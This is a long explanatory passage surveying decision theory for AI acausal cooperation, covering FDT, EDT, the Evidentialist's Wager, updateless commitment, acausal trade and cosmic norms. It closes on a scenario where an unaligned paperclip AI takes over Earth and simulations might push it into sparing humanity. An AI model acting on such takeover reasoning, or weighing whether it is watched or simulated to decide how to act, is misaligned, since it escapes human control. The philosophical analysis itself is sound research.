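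### What functional decision theory adds

FDT handles the gum case more simply, as it does the smoking lesion, because the agent doesn't need to detect its own cravings or decide how much self-knowledge to take into account. A copy's choice depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure and the gene doesn't, so an FDT agent chews the gum and cooperates with its copy. An AI that helped aliens on these grounds could also answer the charge that it was arranging good news for itself, since it would see itself as deciding what a shared procedure does.

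Nobody has a general definition of this kind of dependence. A deterministic procedure has only one output for a given input, so asking what would follow from a different output means supposing a contradiction, like asking what else would be true if 507 divided by 13 were 49. Yudkowsky and Soares leave a general theory of such suppositions as an open problem.

It is also unclear when two systems run the same procedure. In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the machine computes the negative of every answer. If it means the opposite, the machine does the same sums as our calculators. MacAskill argued that the physical facts about the machines don't determine which description is right, and so don't determine whether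 the two run the same procedure.

These objections barely weaken the case for cooperating with an exact copy, because any sensible account would count a copy as running the same procedure. They matter much more for an alien AI with different hardware and a different history. FDT can't be applied to such an AI until someone specifies how closely two procedures have to match. EDT requires only a probability for the alien's choice given the agent's own, but the agent needs some basis for that probability. Oesterheld concedes that the general principles behind such correlations are hard to identify, and he suspects that they can't be stated simply.

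### Whether a causal reasoner could get there anyway

A causalist might come to cooperate by changing how she makes decisions. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a perfectly trustworthy being called Omega tells you that tomorrow you will play the donation game against 19 copies of yourself, for a thousand times the usual stakes. Omega will make the copies tonight, and it leaves you a book on how to use self-hypnosis to commit yourself to any action.

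Tomorrow, a CDT player and all her copies would defect, and each would get $5,000. But today her state of mind still affects theirs, because Omega has not yet made the copies. CDT therefore favours reading the book and committing to cooperate before the copying, since this causes all 20 players to cooperate and each gets $38,000.

Instead of preparing for each such case separately, she could adopt a general rule to act in any future situation as she would now commit herself to act. Someone who follows this rule will often behave like a non-causal decision theorist. But the rule helps only with copies and predictions that others base on her after she adopts it, because she can no longer affect earlier ones.

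Most alien civilizations aren't copies of the AI, and its commitments have no more effect on them than its actions do. By causal standards, committing to help them would therefore be as useless as helping them. A CDT agent that redesigned itself would cooperate with its own future copies and with anyone who later modeled it, but it would still ignore the rest of the universe.

If the many-worlds interpretation is right, this circle is a little wider, because near-copies of the AI appear constantly and a commitment it makes now will affect them all. Oesterheld concludes that a weaker form of his argument applies even to causalists. But these partners are not very useful here, because most of them would have inherited the AI's human values. If humanity made the commitment before building such an AI, the partners might be more varied, since AIs in different branches could end up with different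 goals, but they would all still come from Earth and the commitment would not benefit aliens.

A causalist who suspects that she is in a simulation has another reason to take one box. The being in Newcomb's problem might predict her choice by simulating her, in which case she can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the being fills the box. Oesterheld notes that CDT may then favour taking one box, as long as the simulated agent cares about what the real one receives. If *s* is the probability that she is the simulation, taking one box secures $1,000,000 for the real agent with probability *s* and gives up $1,000 with probability 1 − *s*, so it is better when *s* is above about 0.1%.

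An AI with universe-wide values would meet Oesterheld's condition, because it cares about human values wherever someone might serve them. If an alien civilization were simulating the AI to decide how to treat human values, the AI's choice could causally affect what that civilization does. But this gives a causalist no reason to help civilizations that aren't simulating anyone, or that have never thought of us, and evidential cooperation includes both kinds.

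### The Evidentialist's Wager

An AI doesn't have to be certain of any decision theory. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruistic agent who thinks CDT is probably right should usually act as EDT recommends anyway.

"The Evidentialist's Wager" uses a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only that box, and none if the predictor expected the agent to take both. For a causalist, taking both boxes saves one extra life. For an evidentialist, taking box B alone saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. If an agent gives evidential decision theory a credence of only 1%, and weights the stakes under each theory by her credence in it, she gets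 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 in favour of one box and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of two, so she takes both.

Suppose that other people elsewhere face the same problem, and that her taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same. Each person adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes but nothing to the causal stakes, because she has no effect on what they do. With 1,025 such people, the evidential stakes reach 99 lives and her two options are equally good. With any more, she should take one box, even though she is 99% sure that EDT is wrong.

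The calculation is similar for an AI deciding whether to help aliens. Suppose helping would mean a loss of 1 unit for human values, each of *n* civilizations could provide 2 units in return, and each is one percentage point more likely to do so if the AI helps. The expected value of helping is then −1 under CDT and 0.02*n* − 1 under EDT. If the AI has credence *p* in EDT and the rest in CDT, the credence-weighted value of helping is positive when *n* is more than 50/*p*, which is 5,000 at a credence of 1%.

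This simple version leaves out what civilizations that share human values lose, and those losses grow along with the gains. The Wager therefore strengthens the case for whatever EDT recommends. If EDT recommends against cooperating, because too few of the correlated agents have other values, the Wager favors keeping the galaxies.

It also assumes that an agent ought to hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues support this with a case in which the opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Even people who favour CDT may feel that they should leave the gum, since by causal standards only the gum is at stake. In another case, before choosing between the boxes of medicine, you can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. Paying seems sensible with so many lives at stake, but only someone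 who takes her own uncertainty about the theories seriously has a reason to do it. A convinced causalist would keep the $5 and take both boxes, and a convinced evidentialist would keep the $5 and take one.

Hedging leads to a regress, however, because an agent who is uncertain about decision theories can also be uncertain about how to act under that uncertainty. One rival to hedging, "My Favourite Theory", is to follow only the theory you find most probable. A causalist who adopted it would keep her galaxies. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and don't claim to solve it. They conclude only that if you ought to hedge, you should generally do what EDT recommends.

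The Wager also requires a common scale for the stakes. Stakes are hard to compare across moral theories, since utilitarianism and a theory of duties have no shared unit. Decision theories are easier to compare because EDT and CDT can use the same values for outcomes and differ only in the probabilities they attach to them. A critic may object that this scale is biased, since in a large universe it nearly always makes the evidential stakes bigger. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case in which it makes them smaller. You are choosing between boxes of money for charity, while an evil twin whose choice always matches yours chooses between boxes for an anti-charity that hold half as much. The causal stakes are $10,000. The evidential stakes would be $9,600 without the twin, but the harm he does cancels half of that, leaving $4,800.

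A large universe could contain many evil twins, along with agents who tend to do the opposite of what we do. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if the helpful and harmful correlations exactly balanced. But an agent who had no idea which kind was more common would expect them to cancel out, even if they didn't, so she needs some reason to expect more of the helpful kind. MacAskill and colleagues argue by ordinary induction that, unless she has grounds for thinking she is special, she should expect agents who resemble her to choose as she does.

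If the universe is infinite, the evidential stakes have no upper limit, while the causal stakes don't change. MacAskill and colleagues compare the options within larger and larger regions centred on the agent, and beyond some size, any credence in EDT above zero is enough to favour its recommendation. This makes the exact exchange rate between the theories irrelevant, but it also proves too much, because a one-in-a-trillion credence in EDT would decide the choice, and so would an equally tiny credence in any other theory on which a single choice has a bearing on infinitely many others. The method also has the same rearrangement problem as averages over a growing sphere. The finite version of the Wager doesn't depend on such extremes. In the example of the AI and the *n* civilizations, an AI with 20% credence in EDT would need only 250 partners.

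## Whether our choices correlate with those of agents who hold other values

Someone who accepts EDT and is sure that the universe contains many other agents may still have no reason to help aliens. Suppose a billion other suffering reducers will choose as one suffering reducer does, but her choice is no evidence about what any art lover does. If she helps the art lovers, she should expect a billion suffering reducers to help them too, each giving up a unit of suffering reduction and getting nothing in return. Under EDT, she should therefore keep reducing suffering, as she would have if she had never heard of acausal cooperation.

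She might still gain by coordinating with agents who share her values. For instance, if she wants as many theorems as possible proved somewhere in the universe, it helps if like-minded agents don't all work on the same one. But such coordination would only serve her own values more efficiently.

A slight correlation with the art lovers may not be enough either. Suppose there are a billion agents of each kind, and her helping raises each suffering reducer's chance of helping by 50 percentage points but each art lover's by only 1 point. She can expect 500 million more suffering reducers to give up a unit each, and 10 million more art lovers to provide 100 units each, so she gains a billion units and loses 500 million. If the art lovers' chance rose by only a tenth of a point, she would gain 100 million units and still lose 500 million. So it matters how strongly our choices correlate with those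 of agents who hold other values, compared with those of agents who share ours.

### Values and decision procedures

Oesterheld argues that an agent's values are largely independent of how it makes decisions, since a decision theory can be applied to any goals. He imagines 20 sadists playing a donation game where the reward is hours to torture a victim, not money. Each gets more hours when all cooperate, so if they think alike, they should cooperate under a non-causal decision theory. Defecting would be morally better because it means less torture. An agent can therefore reason about decisions exactly as we do and still have goals that appall us.

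Some moral realists would object that any rational agent who investigates morality will arrive at the same values. If so, agents who reasoned well enough to cooperate would already want the same things and have no differences to trade over. Oesterheld answers that agents can cooperate without having found the one correct decision theory, since several theories recommend cooperation. He also sees no sign of values converging in this way. Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, agree that non-causal considerations matter, but their values differ greatly. Two people are a tiny sample, though they show that such agreement doesn't require shared values.

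When agents have different goals, choosing "likewise" means acting for the same reason, not performing the same physical act. In another of Oesterheld's examples, Anna has a wound on her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. If Bob later has a wound on his left arm, we expect him to bandage that arm rather than his right one, because we understand why Anna bandaged hers. Similarly, if an agent helps other values because of the evidential argument, that is evidence that other agents who take the argument seriously will help too, whatever form their help takes, but it is not evidence about agents who dismiss the argument.

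An agent's reasons for choosing a policy also explain why it can't tailor the policy to suit itself. A player called Dennis might like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But the reasoning that leads him to this rule would lead a player called Dana to make an exception for Dana instead, so he should expect every player to make an exception for themselves and defect.

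This shows that agents can share a decision theory while holding different values. How often they do is an empirical question. Oesterheld expects some link between values and decision theories but thinks it very unlikely to be strong enough to matter much. He also raises the possibility that the choices of agents with the same values are especially strongly correlated, and leaves it to further research.

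### Negative correlation

Oesterheld finds it implausible that, in general, our cooperating is evidence that other agents defect. Suppose you believe that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered the question cooperate, and you then learn that one of them, picked at random, cooperates. You would probably raise your estimate a little, whereas you ought to lower it if agents correlated negatively with one another. A few eccentric agents may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but evolution is unlikely to favor them.

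An agent might try to become negatively correlated with others on purpose, hoping to defect while everyone else cooperates. But to do the opposite of what others do, it would have to find out what they do and cooperate whenever they defected. The agent also gains nothing from the plan. If it isn't already correlated with anyone, it can defect without the plan. If it is positively correlated with others, adopting the plan is evidence that they will adopt it too, so it should expect more defection than if it had cooperated.

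There is a mathematical limit as well. If Alice always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Carol, then Alice and Carol always act alike. To generalize this, count each agent's choice as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The *covariance* of two such choices measures how far they rise and fall together, and it lies between −1/4 and +1/4. The variance of the total number of cooperators among *n* agents equals the sum of their individual variances, none of which can exceed 1/4, plus the covariances of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Since a variance can't be negative, those covariances can't add up to less than −*n*/4. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the bound that Oesterheld states:

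average covariance ≥ −1/(4(*n* − 1)).

With a billion agents, the average covariance between two agents can't fall below about −0.00000000025, but it can be as high as +0.25 if they are all perfectly correlated. The average agent's covariances with all the others can therefore sum to anything from −1/4 to about 250 million. Oesterheld suggests it is prudent to assume that positive correlations dominate, because we would have so little influence if they didn't.

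The bound applies only to averages. It would still hold if one agent did the opposite of a billion others who all act alike, so the argument works only if we assume that we are not that agent. Oesterheld grants that the argument's details, and whether it works at all, depend on how likely one thinks the various patterns of covariance are. The bound also has no bearing on evil twins, agents who choose as we do but have opposing aims.

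### How much two minds must share

The average correlation between agents' choices could be positive even if nearly all of the correlation were between agents who share values. This is the main worry behind the challenge to premises 3 and 5. Sceptics point out that two agents can use the same decision theory and still choose differently. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, one evidential reasoner might cooperate because she has good evidence that the other thinks as she does, while the other defects because he has seen no such evidence or finds it weak. Both would have applied EDT correctly. For their choices to correlate, they also need similar evidence and similar ways of forming beliefs from it.

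Human beliefs about acausal cooperation are fickle. A person might accept the case for it from a friend over dinner and reject it from a stranger the next morning. If she can't rely on her own future choice to match today's, she has even less reason to rely on an alien's. The minds most likely to choose as she does are those with much the same history, and they will tend to have much the same values.

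Unrelated minds might match hers by coincidence, as unrelated animals sometimes evolve similar bodies. But the few that did would be an unrepresentative sample of the agents who cooperate acausally, and their values could be unusual too. She would have to guess what they wanted, and if she guessed wrong, she would be giving up resources for agents whose choices had nothing to do with hers.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that the idea should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide advanced superintelligences either. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making on which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. One reason to expect this is that real choices are less abstract than the donation game. A suffering reducer who considers giving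 up a project is deciding whether to leave some particular misery in place, and another suffering reducer may face the same kind of decision, while an art lover faces nothing quite like it.

The worry about fickleness applies more to people than to a mature AI, whose conclusions might not depend on its mood or on who was speaking. Oesterheld thinks that two AIs explicitly built on the same decision theory may correlate more than two humans do. If there are a few best ways to weigh evidence, AIs from unrelated civilizations could also arrive at similar beliefs. But this reply works only if their reasoning converges while their values remain different, and it doesn't show that they would correlate with each other nearly as strongly as with AIs that share their goals.

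Nguyen and Aldred suggest that even two civilizations with no concrete options in common could both commit to doing their best, from then on, for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. They think many kinds of agent would naturally think of this commitment and face it in reasonably similar circumstances. They add that even if we can cooperate with only a narrow set of agents, that set's values may roughly represent those of a larger set, such as all evolved civilizations and their digital descendants. They know of unpublished work arguing that the differences between agents' options are severe enough to make the idea irrelevant, but they expect those differences only to reduce its value.

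If the AI could back out of such a commitment, it would face a concrete choice again when the time came to give up a galaxy, and its decision might be evidence only about other agents in that particular position. A commitment it couldn't break would avoid this problem, but it would also stop the AI from correcting a mistake in an argument it had accepted early on.

### Correlations that no one can check

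Two very capable AIs might disagree about how strongly their choices correlate and have no way to resolve the disagreement. Past behaviour may not help them resolve it. Oesterheld notes that if two identical agents cooperate every time, their record shows no statistical correlation, because neither agent's choice ever varies.

Experience can only partly correct an AI's beliefs about correlation. Before choosing whether to cooperate or defect, an agent predicts what the other agent will do in each case. It then makes one choice and never tests its prediction for the other. An agent that defects because it expects its cooperation to go unmatched will never find out whether it was wrong. Two AIs could agree on every theorem they had both proved and still have learned to judge these untested predictions differently. Each might then turn down an arrangement that both would have wanted.

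These beliefs are not arbitrary, however, since no sensible method of reasoning would treat an exact copy's choice as independent of one's own. AIs will also have tested their methods on questions that do have checkable answers, and the methods that do well there may also agree on most of the conditionals. That is a reasonable hope, but nobody has shown this for minds with different origins.

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* separates two kinds of uncertainty. Alice may not know which algorithm Bob uses, and ordinary investigation can help with that. Or she may know everything she will ever know about both their algorithms and still be unsure what probabilities to infer from them. Only further reflection could resolve this second kind of uncertainty, which Finnveden expects to create strange problems for standard theories of probability.

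Agents can still cooperate when their beliefs about correlation don't match. In Finnveden's example, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to give $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice shifts the probability of Bob's corresponding choice by 50 percentage points, but not Carol's. Bob thinks the same about his choice and Carol's, and Carol thinks the same about hers and Alice's. If Alice gives the money to Bob, the corresponding act is for Bob to give to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she gives it to Carol, the corresponding act is for Bob to give to Alice, so she receives an expected $1.50 for her $1.

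Alice should therefore help the person who sees their own choice as evidence about Alice's. Similarly, an AI choosing which aliens to help would have to find out which of them see their own choices as evidence about what the AI does. This is harder to find out than which aliens resemble the AI.

### Large numbers and wagers

One objection is that our choices correlate mainly with those of agents like us. The large number of agents whose choices correlate weakly with ours does little to answer this, because a larger universe also contains more agents like us.

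A bolder answer is to bet that the correlations are strong. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein 2018) outlines three wagers for the view that acausal cooperation should affect what we do. A wager on correlation might work as follows in the example of the billion suffering reducers and the billion art lovers. Suppose that a suffering reducer's choice to help either correlates with nobody else's choice or raises everyone's chance of helping by 50 percentage points. If there is no correlation, her values lose 1 unit when she helps. If there is strong correlation, 500 million more art lovers provide 100 units each and 500 million more suffering reducers give up 1 unit each, for a net gain of 49.5 billion units. She should therefore help even if she thinks the chance of strong correlation is only one in a billion.

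This makes the bet look safer than it is. Suppose the more likely alternative is that her choice correlates strongly with those of other suffering reducers and with nobody else's. Helping is then evidence that her values lose 500 million units, and it is worthwhile only if her credence that the art lovers' choices also correlate with hers is more than 1%. If each art lover could provide only 2 units, she would need a credence of more than 50%.

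Strong correlations are most believable between near-copies. If we accept a wager for acting as if our choices had great evidential weight, we may therefore mostly add weight to agents who already share our values. Nguyen and Aldred say that our influence on exact copies doesn't affect what we should do, since copies want what we want. That seems right when we are choosing between two ways of serving our own values, but when we are deciding whether to give something up for agents with other values, what our copies would give up also counts.

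A wager can still justify helping when the help would be worth much more to the recipient than to the giver. But we still need to estimate how much of the correlation in our choices is with agents who share our values, and how much is with agents who don't.

### What a very capable AI already knows

An AI could lose its evidential reason to cooperate by learning what other agents will do. In the donation game, the postal worker removed the player's reason to send C by telling her what the others would do. An AI that could simulate alien civilizations in enough detail would lose its reason in the same way, because its own choice would no longer give it evidence about theirs.

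The loss can be gradual. Suppose the AI starts with no idea how common cooperation is and treats its own choice as one more draw from the same pool as everyone else's. By Laplace's rule of succession, it should expect two-thirds of the others to cooperate if it cooperates and one-third if it defects. Once it has seen what *N* realistically simulated civilizations choose, the gap shrinks to 1/(*N* + 3). After 997 simulations, its own choice shifts the expected share of cooperators by only a tenth of a percentage point.

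With enough civilizations, a tenth of a point could still mean many cooperators. But the AI's knowledge may not weaken all its correlations equally. It can learn what strangers do by simulating them, but it can't learn what its near-copies will do without working out its own decision, so its correlations with near-copies last until it decides. A well-informed AI might therefore correlate mostly with agents who share its values, and EDT would then give it no reason to help agents with other values.

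The AI could also learn too much about its own position, like a player who discovers she is at the top of the ladder. An AI that controls many galaxies already knows it is powerful, though it may not know how it compares with the most powerful civilizations elsewhere.

Some information is harmless or even useful. Finnveden shows that if no agent can predict another's choice, learning how others reason may raise or lower an agent's estimate of its influence but doesn't change it on average. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and their correlation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. If Alice pays without checking the correlation, she loses 10 cents on average. If both check first and pay only when it is 0.5, she gains 25 cents on average, minus the cost of checking.

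This suggests that an EDT agent should study how aliens think without finding out what they choose. A very capable AI would find that hard, because once it knew enough about an alien's reasoning and circumstances, it could work out the choice.

### Whether updatelessness restores the evidence

An updateless AI could run its simulations and still follow the policy it would have chosen before running them. If that policy was to help alien civilizations, the AI would still have reason to help them after finding out what they do. Oesterheld recommends updatelessness because an agent who had reasoned well all along would have committed in advance to ignore harmful information. He considers justifications that don't rely on prior commitment less well established.

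DiGiovanni cares intrinsically only about the real world and sees no independent reason to accept the norms of consistency over time that philosophers use to defend updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, the $10,000 is part of a possibility that did not happen. An AI that had learned what aliens choose would be in a similar position. If it cared only about what actually happens, it might see no point in giving up galaxies because its choice would have been evidence of theirs if it had known less.

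An agent may be able to bind itself beforehand, but such commitments have limits. Finnveden asks what sort of successor an ordinary EDT agent would build. Alice and Bob each build either a successor that always defects or an updateless one. The successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice thinks it 50% likely that Bob will build an updateless successor, which would almost certainly choose as an updateless successor of hers would. Her updateless successor would therefore cooperate, expecting to gain $4. But Alice doesn't regard her own choice of successor as evidence about what Bob or his successor will do. From her point of view, an updateless successor would give away a dollar for nothing, so she builds the one that always defects.

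Finnveden suspects that this holds generally. An EDT agent would want its successor to help the agents it was correlated with when it chose the successor, rather than act on the successor's own new correlations. A commitment made by people or an early AI would then rest on their correlations, and on the sceptical view their choices are the least likely to match those of strangers. But if the AI waited until its reasoning was orderly enough to match that of distant AIs, it might know too much by then. Nguyen and Aldred mention shrinking influence as a possible reason to commit early.

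An AI that was updateless from the start would not have to choose when to commit. Its designers would still have to decide which knowledge it should set aside, including mathematical knowledge, since the result of a simulation is in effect the answer to a very long calculation. Setting knowledge aside can only restore the correlations the AI had before it learned anything. If those correlations were already much weaker with agents who hold other values, an updateless AI would have as little reason to help them as an ordinary one.

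## Acausal trade and cosmic norms

An AI might have a reason to help aliens even if they think quite differently from it, as long as each side can work out what the other will do and why. Neither can observe the other, so each has to start from general knowledge about which kinds of civilization are likely to exist and how they would make decisions. If both do this well enough, they can make a deal without communicating.

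### A trade in four steps

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, imagines one civilization that cares about animal welfare and another that cares about beautiful paperclips. Suppose the AI acts for the first. A trade could go like this:

1. The AI works out that a civilization of paperclip lovers probably exists somewhere, and that it could give many animals happy lives at little cost to itself.
2. The AI works out how the paperclip lovers decide. It concludes that they will look after animals if they predict that the AI is making paperclips, but not otherwise.
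3. The paperclip lovers reach the matching conclusion about the AI, which is that it will make paperclips only if it predicts that they are looking after animals.
4. The AI makes paperclips, and the paperclip lovers look after animals.

The trade depends on the "only if". If the paperclip lovers were going to look after animals anyway, the AI could keep its resources and lose nothing. If they were never going to, the AI would waste resources on paperclips. Soares, who helped develop FDT, illustrates this with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. An FDT agent in a prisoner's dilemma against the rock defects, because the rock would "cooperate" whatever the agent was like.

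The predictions don't have to be perfect. Suppose the AI loses 1 unit of value by making the paperclips, the animals' happy lives are worth 3 units to it, and the paperclip lovers predict its choice correctly with probability *r*. If it makes paperclips, its expected value is 3*r* − 1. If it doesn't, the paperclip lovers help only if they predict wrongly, so its expected value is 3(1 − *r*). Making paperclips is better when *r* is above two-thirds. If the happy lives were worth 10 units, *r* would only need to exceed 55%.

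A causalist would refuse this trade, as she refuses evidential cooperation, unless she thought the paperclip lovers might be simulating her.

### How trade differs from evidential cooperation

Evidential cooperation relies on similarity between the agents, so an agent that wants to reduce suffering doesn't have to find out what any particular art lover does. In acausal trade, an agent relies on a model of its partner to verify that the partner will deliver. Otherwise, a partner that only appeared to keep its side of the deal could take the paperclips and give nothing back.

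Knowledge also affects the two differently. Evidential cooperators can lose their reason to help by learning too much about what others choose, whereas a trader needs to know a lot about how its partner's choice depends on its own. This seems to give trade a partial advantage for a very capable AI, but the AI must still be updateless or follow something like FDT to complete the trade. Once an ordinary EDT agent had worked out that the paperclip lovers were in fact looking after animals, it would see no further reason to help them in return. The paperclip lovers could foresee that and would not look after the animals in the first place.

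Oesterheld describes superrationality as a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents already know enough to see that their choices correlate and can skip the detailed modelling. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that the two are distinct. If two agents think alike except that only one has started to take their correlation into account, that difference might break the correlation. So an evidential cooperator has to ask whether her current reasoning matches the other agent's reasoning about her, which is close to what a trader has to ask.

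One possible reply is that evidential cooperation doesn't require the other party to reason at all. If an agent's cooperating were evidence that a distant boulder would roll the right way, that would be a reason to cooperate under EDT, even though the agent couldn't bargain with the boulder. Evidential cooperation is therefore possible in principle without acausal trade. Between real agents, the difference may be mostly a matter of how much each has to know about the other.

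### Reasoning about a partner without simulating it

If an AI and the paperclip lovers try to predict each other by simulation, the AI's simulation of the paperclip lovers must contain a simulation of the AI, which must contain another simulation of the paperclip lovers, and so on without end. Critch argues that agents can avoid this by proving things about each other instead, just as someone can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without trying every pair.

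The idea comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about systems that can reason about their own proofs. Critch recommends a simpler relative called Payor's Lemma, which can be proved in six lines. Suppose each of two AIs cooperates if it can prove that *a proof that both cooperate would lead to both cooperating*. Let *x* mean "both AIs cooperate" and □ mean "there is a proof that". Then □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* is true, and it follows from the lemma that both AIs cooperate.

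Suppose there were a proof that both AIs cooperate. Then the italicized statement would also be provable, because an "if this, then that" statement is true whenever its second half is. Both AIs could find a proof of it, and their rule would tell them to cooperate. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both cooperate. This conclusion is the italicized statement, so the argument has proved it. Both AIs can find the same argument, so both cooperate. Against a player that always defects, an AI with this rule finds no such proof, so it defects too.

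The lemma shows that mutual prediction need not loop forever, but the argument assumes that each AI knows the other's decision rule exactly and has time to search for proofs. Two AIs that had never met would know each other's rules only roughly, if at all. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* is unconvinced that such proofs are the right model of acausal trade, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond simple prisoner's dilemmas. The reviewer still expects some other mathematical justification for superrationality to exist.

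### Trading with everyone at once

Even if the AI could model the paperclip lovers, it would have to start again for the next civilization. Critch thinks it would do better to ask what the whole "acausal economy" (all the civilizations that trade in this way) values, and to produce that. Many civilizations could then reward it at once. Suppose a galaxy of paperclips is worth 100 units to one civilization and nothing to 999 others, while a galaxy of something else is worth 1 unit to each of the thousand. The second galaxy creates ten times as much value for potential partners, and the AI doesn't have to tell them apart.

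Critch also thinks that civilizations could settle on shared norms. They might agree not to make trades that harm outsiders, or refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do in an embargo. On this view, norms matter more than individual deals, and many would be familiar to us, such as honesty and nonviolence. The most likely norms concern respect for boundaries, from cell membranes and skin to national borders. One such norm would require aliens to get our consent in some way before visiting Earth.

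In a follow-up, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch tries to explain how civilizations could find the same norms without talking. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but not where or when, and both know the phones are down. They will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because that is the obvious guess about what the other will do. Game theorists call such an answer a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

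Suppose every civilization is asked whether stealing is good or bad, and each tries to give the most common answer. There is a short argument for "bad", since any society that makes plans needs some stable control over its resources. "Good" is much harder to argue for. Civilizations can expect one another to notice this, so they should converge on "bad".

As Critch points out, a civilization could recognize that "stealing is bad" is the common answer and steal anyway. We might also be wrong about what the common answer is. Suppose 20% of civilizations answer "bad" to some moral question for a simple reason, 10% answer "good" for a simple reason, and 70% answer "good" for a reason too complicated for us to understand. Judging by the reasons we understood, we would expect most to answer "bad". Critch also takes seriously the worry that we would just be projecting our own intuitions onto imagined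 aliens, and tries to guard against it by asking only what norms a civilization needs to function.

The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* thinks this worry is more serious. Most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we can't imagine, and then there would be a norm against spirals that we don't know about. Very powerful agents also have less to fear from others, and so less reason to be nice to them.

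Even if nearly every civilization would recognize certain norms, these may not help the AI much in deciding how to use a spare galaxy. A norm against stealing forbids the AI to take galaxies from distant civilizations, but the AI couldn't reach those anyway. To benefit these civilizations, it would have to know what they want as well as what they forbid.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom also argues that a superintelligent AI should respect norms from beyond Earth, but he relies less on decision theory. His "cosmic host" is the entity or set of entities whose preferences prevail at the largest scale.

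His first premise is that a cosmic host probably exists. It could be the distant civilizations of a large universe, whoever is running our world if it is a simulation, a god, or a superintelligence that humans build later.

The host may also care about places it doesn't control. It might want the people there to do well, and it might have strategic reasons too. For example, Bostrom describes one member of the host that wants humans to act in a certain way because it expects a second member to model humans and treat the first member better as a result.

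The host may also be able to influence such places without reaching them. Its members control regions we might care about, and they can base what they do there on how they predict we will act here. This is acausal trade, though Bostrom does not call it that.

Finally, the host may have norms. Its members could range from fully united to openly hostile, but they might come to share norms because advanced societies tend to develop similar values, because they meet, or because they model one another's choices. Bostrom argues that if such norms exist, we have reason to respect them and to build superintelligence that does too. It should be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates widely and pursues its own goals within those norms. He adds that the host may want us to build such an AI, since the AI would understand the norms better than we do and have far more power to act on them.

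The argument combines several kinds of reason, only one of which is acausal:

| Reason to respect cosmic norms | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| Simulators may reward or punish what the AI does | Prudential and causal |
| The AI may one day meet the host or join it | Prudential and causal |
| Members of the host act on their models of the AI | Prudential and acausal |
| Cosmic norms may be part of what morality is | Moral |
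| A newcomer or a guest should respect the house rules | Moral |
| The host probably understands morality better than we do | Moral |

An AI that cares only about human values could act on any of the prudential reasons, but not on the moral ones unless human values include them. Bostrom observes that some of the prudential reasons may not last, because they depend on particular kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilization might lose. He suspects that the host would judge both what we decide and how we decide it, and warns that "game theory may be morally suspect". An AI that respected cosmic norms only as part of a bargain might not count as a good citizen.

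In 2026, a critic pointed out that the argument rests on a series of assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it. Advanced minds must be rational in some sense we would recognize. At least some must be able to coordinate over vast distances and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Those preferences must give us moral or prudential reasons, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them.

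Any of these could fail. Some advanced civilizations might hide from the rest, and others might lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computation more efficient. If only a small share of them try to influence distant places, it is unclear why their preferences should be norms for everyone else. If a powerful civilization can impose a rule while giving up almost nothing, the critic calls that domination. Domination could make it prudent to obey, but it gives little moral reason to do so. Acausal coordination looks especially doubtful between civilizations that use different decision theories, because their models of one another would be unreliable.

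Bostrom claims only that most of these things may be true, so the objections weaken his conclusion without refuting it. They weaken the acausal part more than the moral part, because someone can defer to a host out of humility without knowing exactly what it wants, but would need those details to trade with it.

### Would anyone pay an unaligned AI to spare us?

Suppose humans fail to align an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it takes over the Earth. Elsewhere in a large universe, other civilizations have aligned their AIs and have resources to spare. Some of them might be versions of humanity in other branches of a many-worlds universe. Could these civilizations offer the paperclip AI something in exchange for letting us live?

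Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that humans could get an unaligned AI to spare them. A successful civilization would run many realistic simulations of societies that are about to build such an AI. If the AI took over in a simulation and, before trying to find out whether it was in one, modified itself never to harm the humans, the civilization would give it ten real planets. Otherwise, it would get at most a server to run on.

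A real AI that had just taken over the Earth would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. A paperclip maximizer therefore does better in expectation by sparing humanity if it assigns a probability above 1/11, or about 9%, to being simulated. Matolcsi regards this as another way of describing acausal trade, in which humans in the worlds where alignment succeeds trade for the lives of humans in the worlds where it fails.

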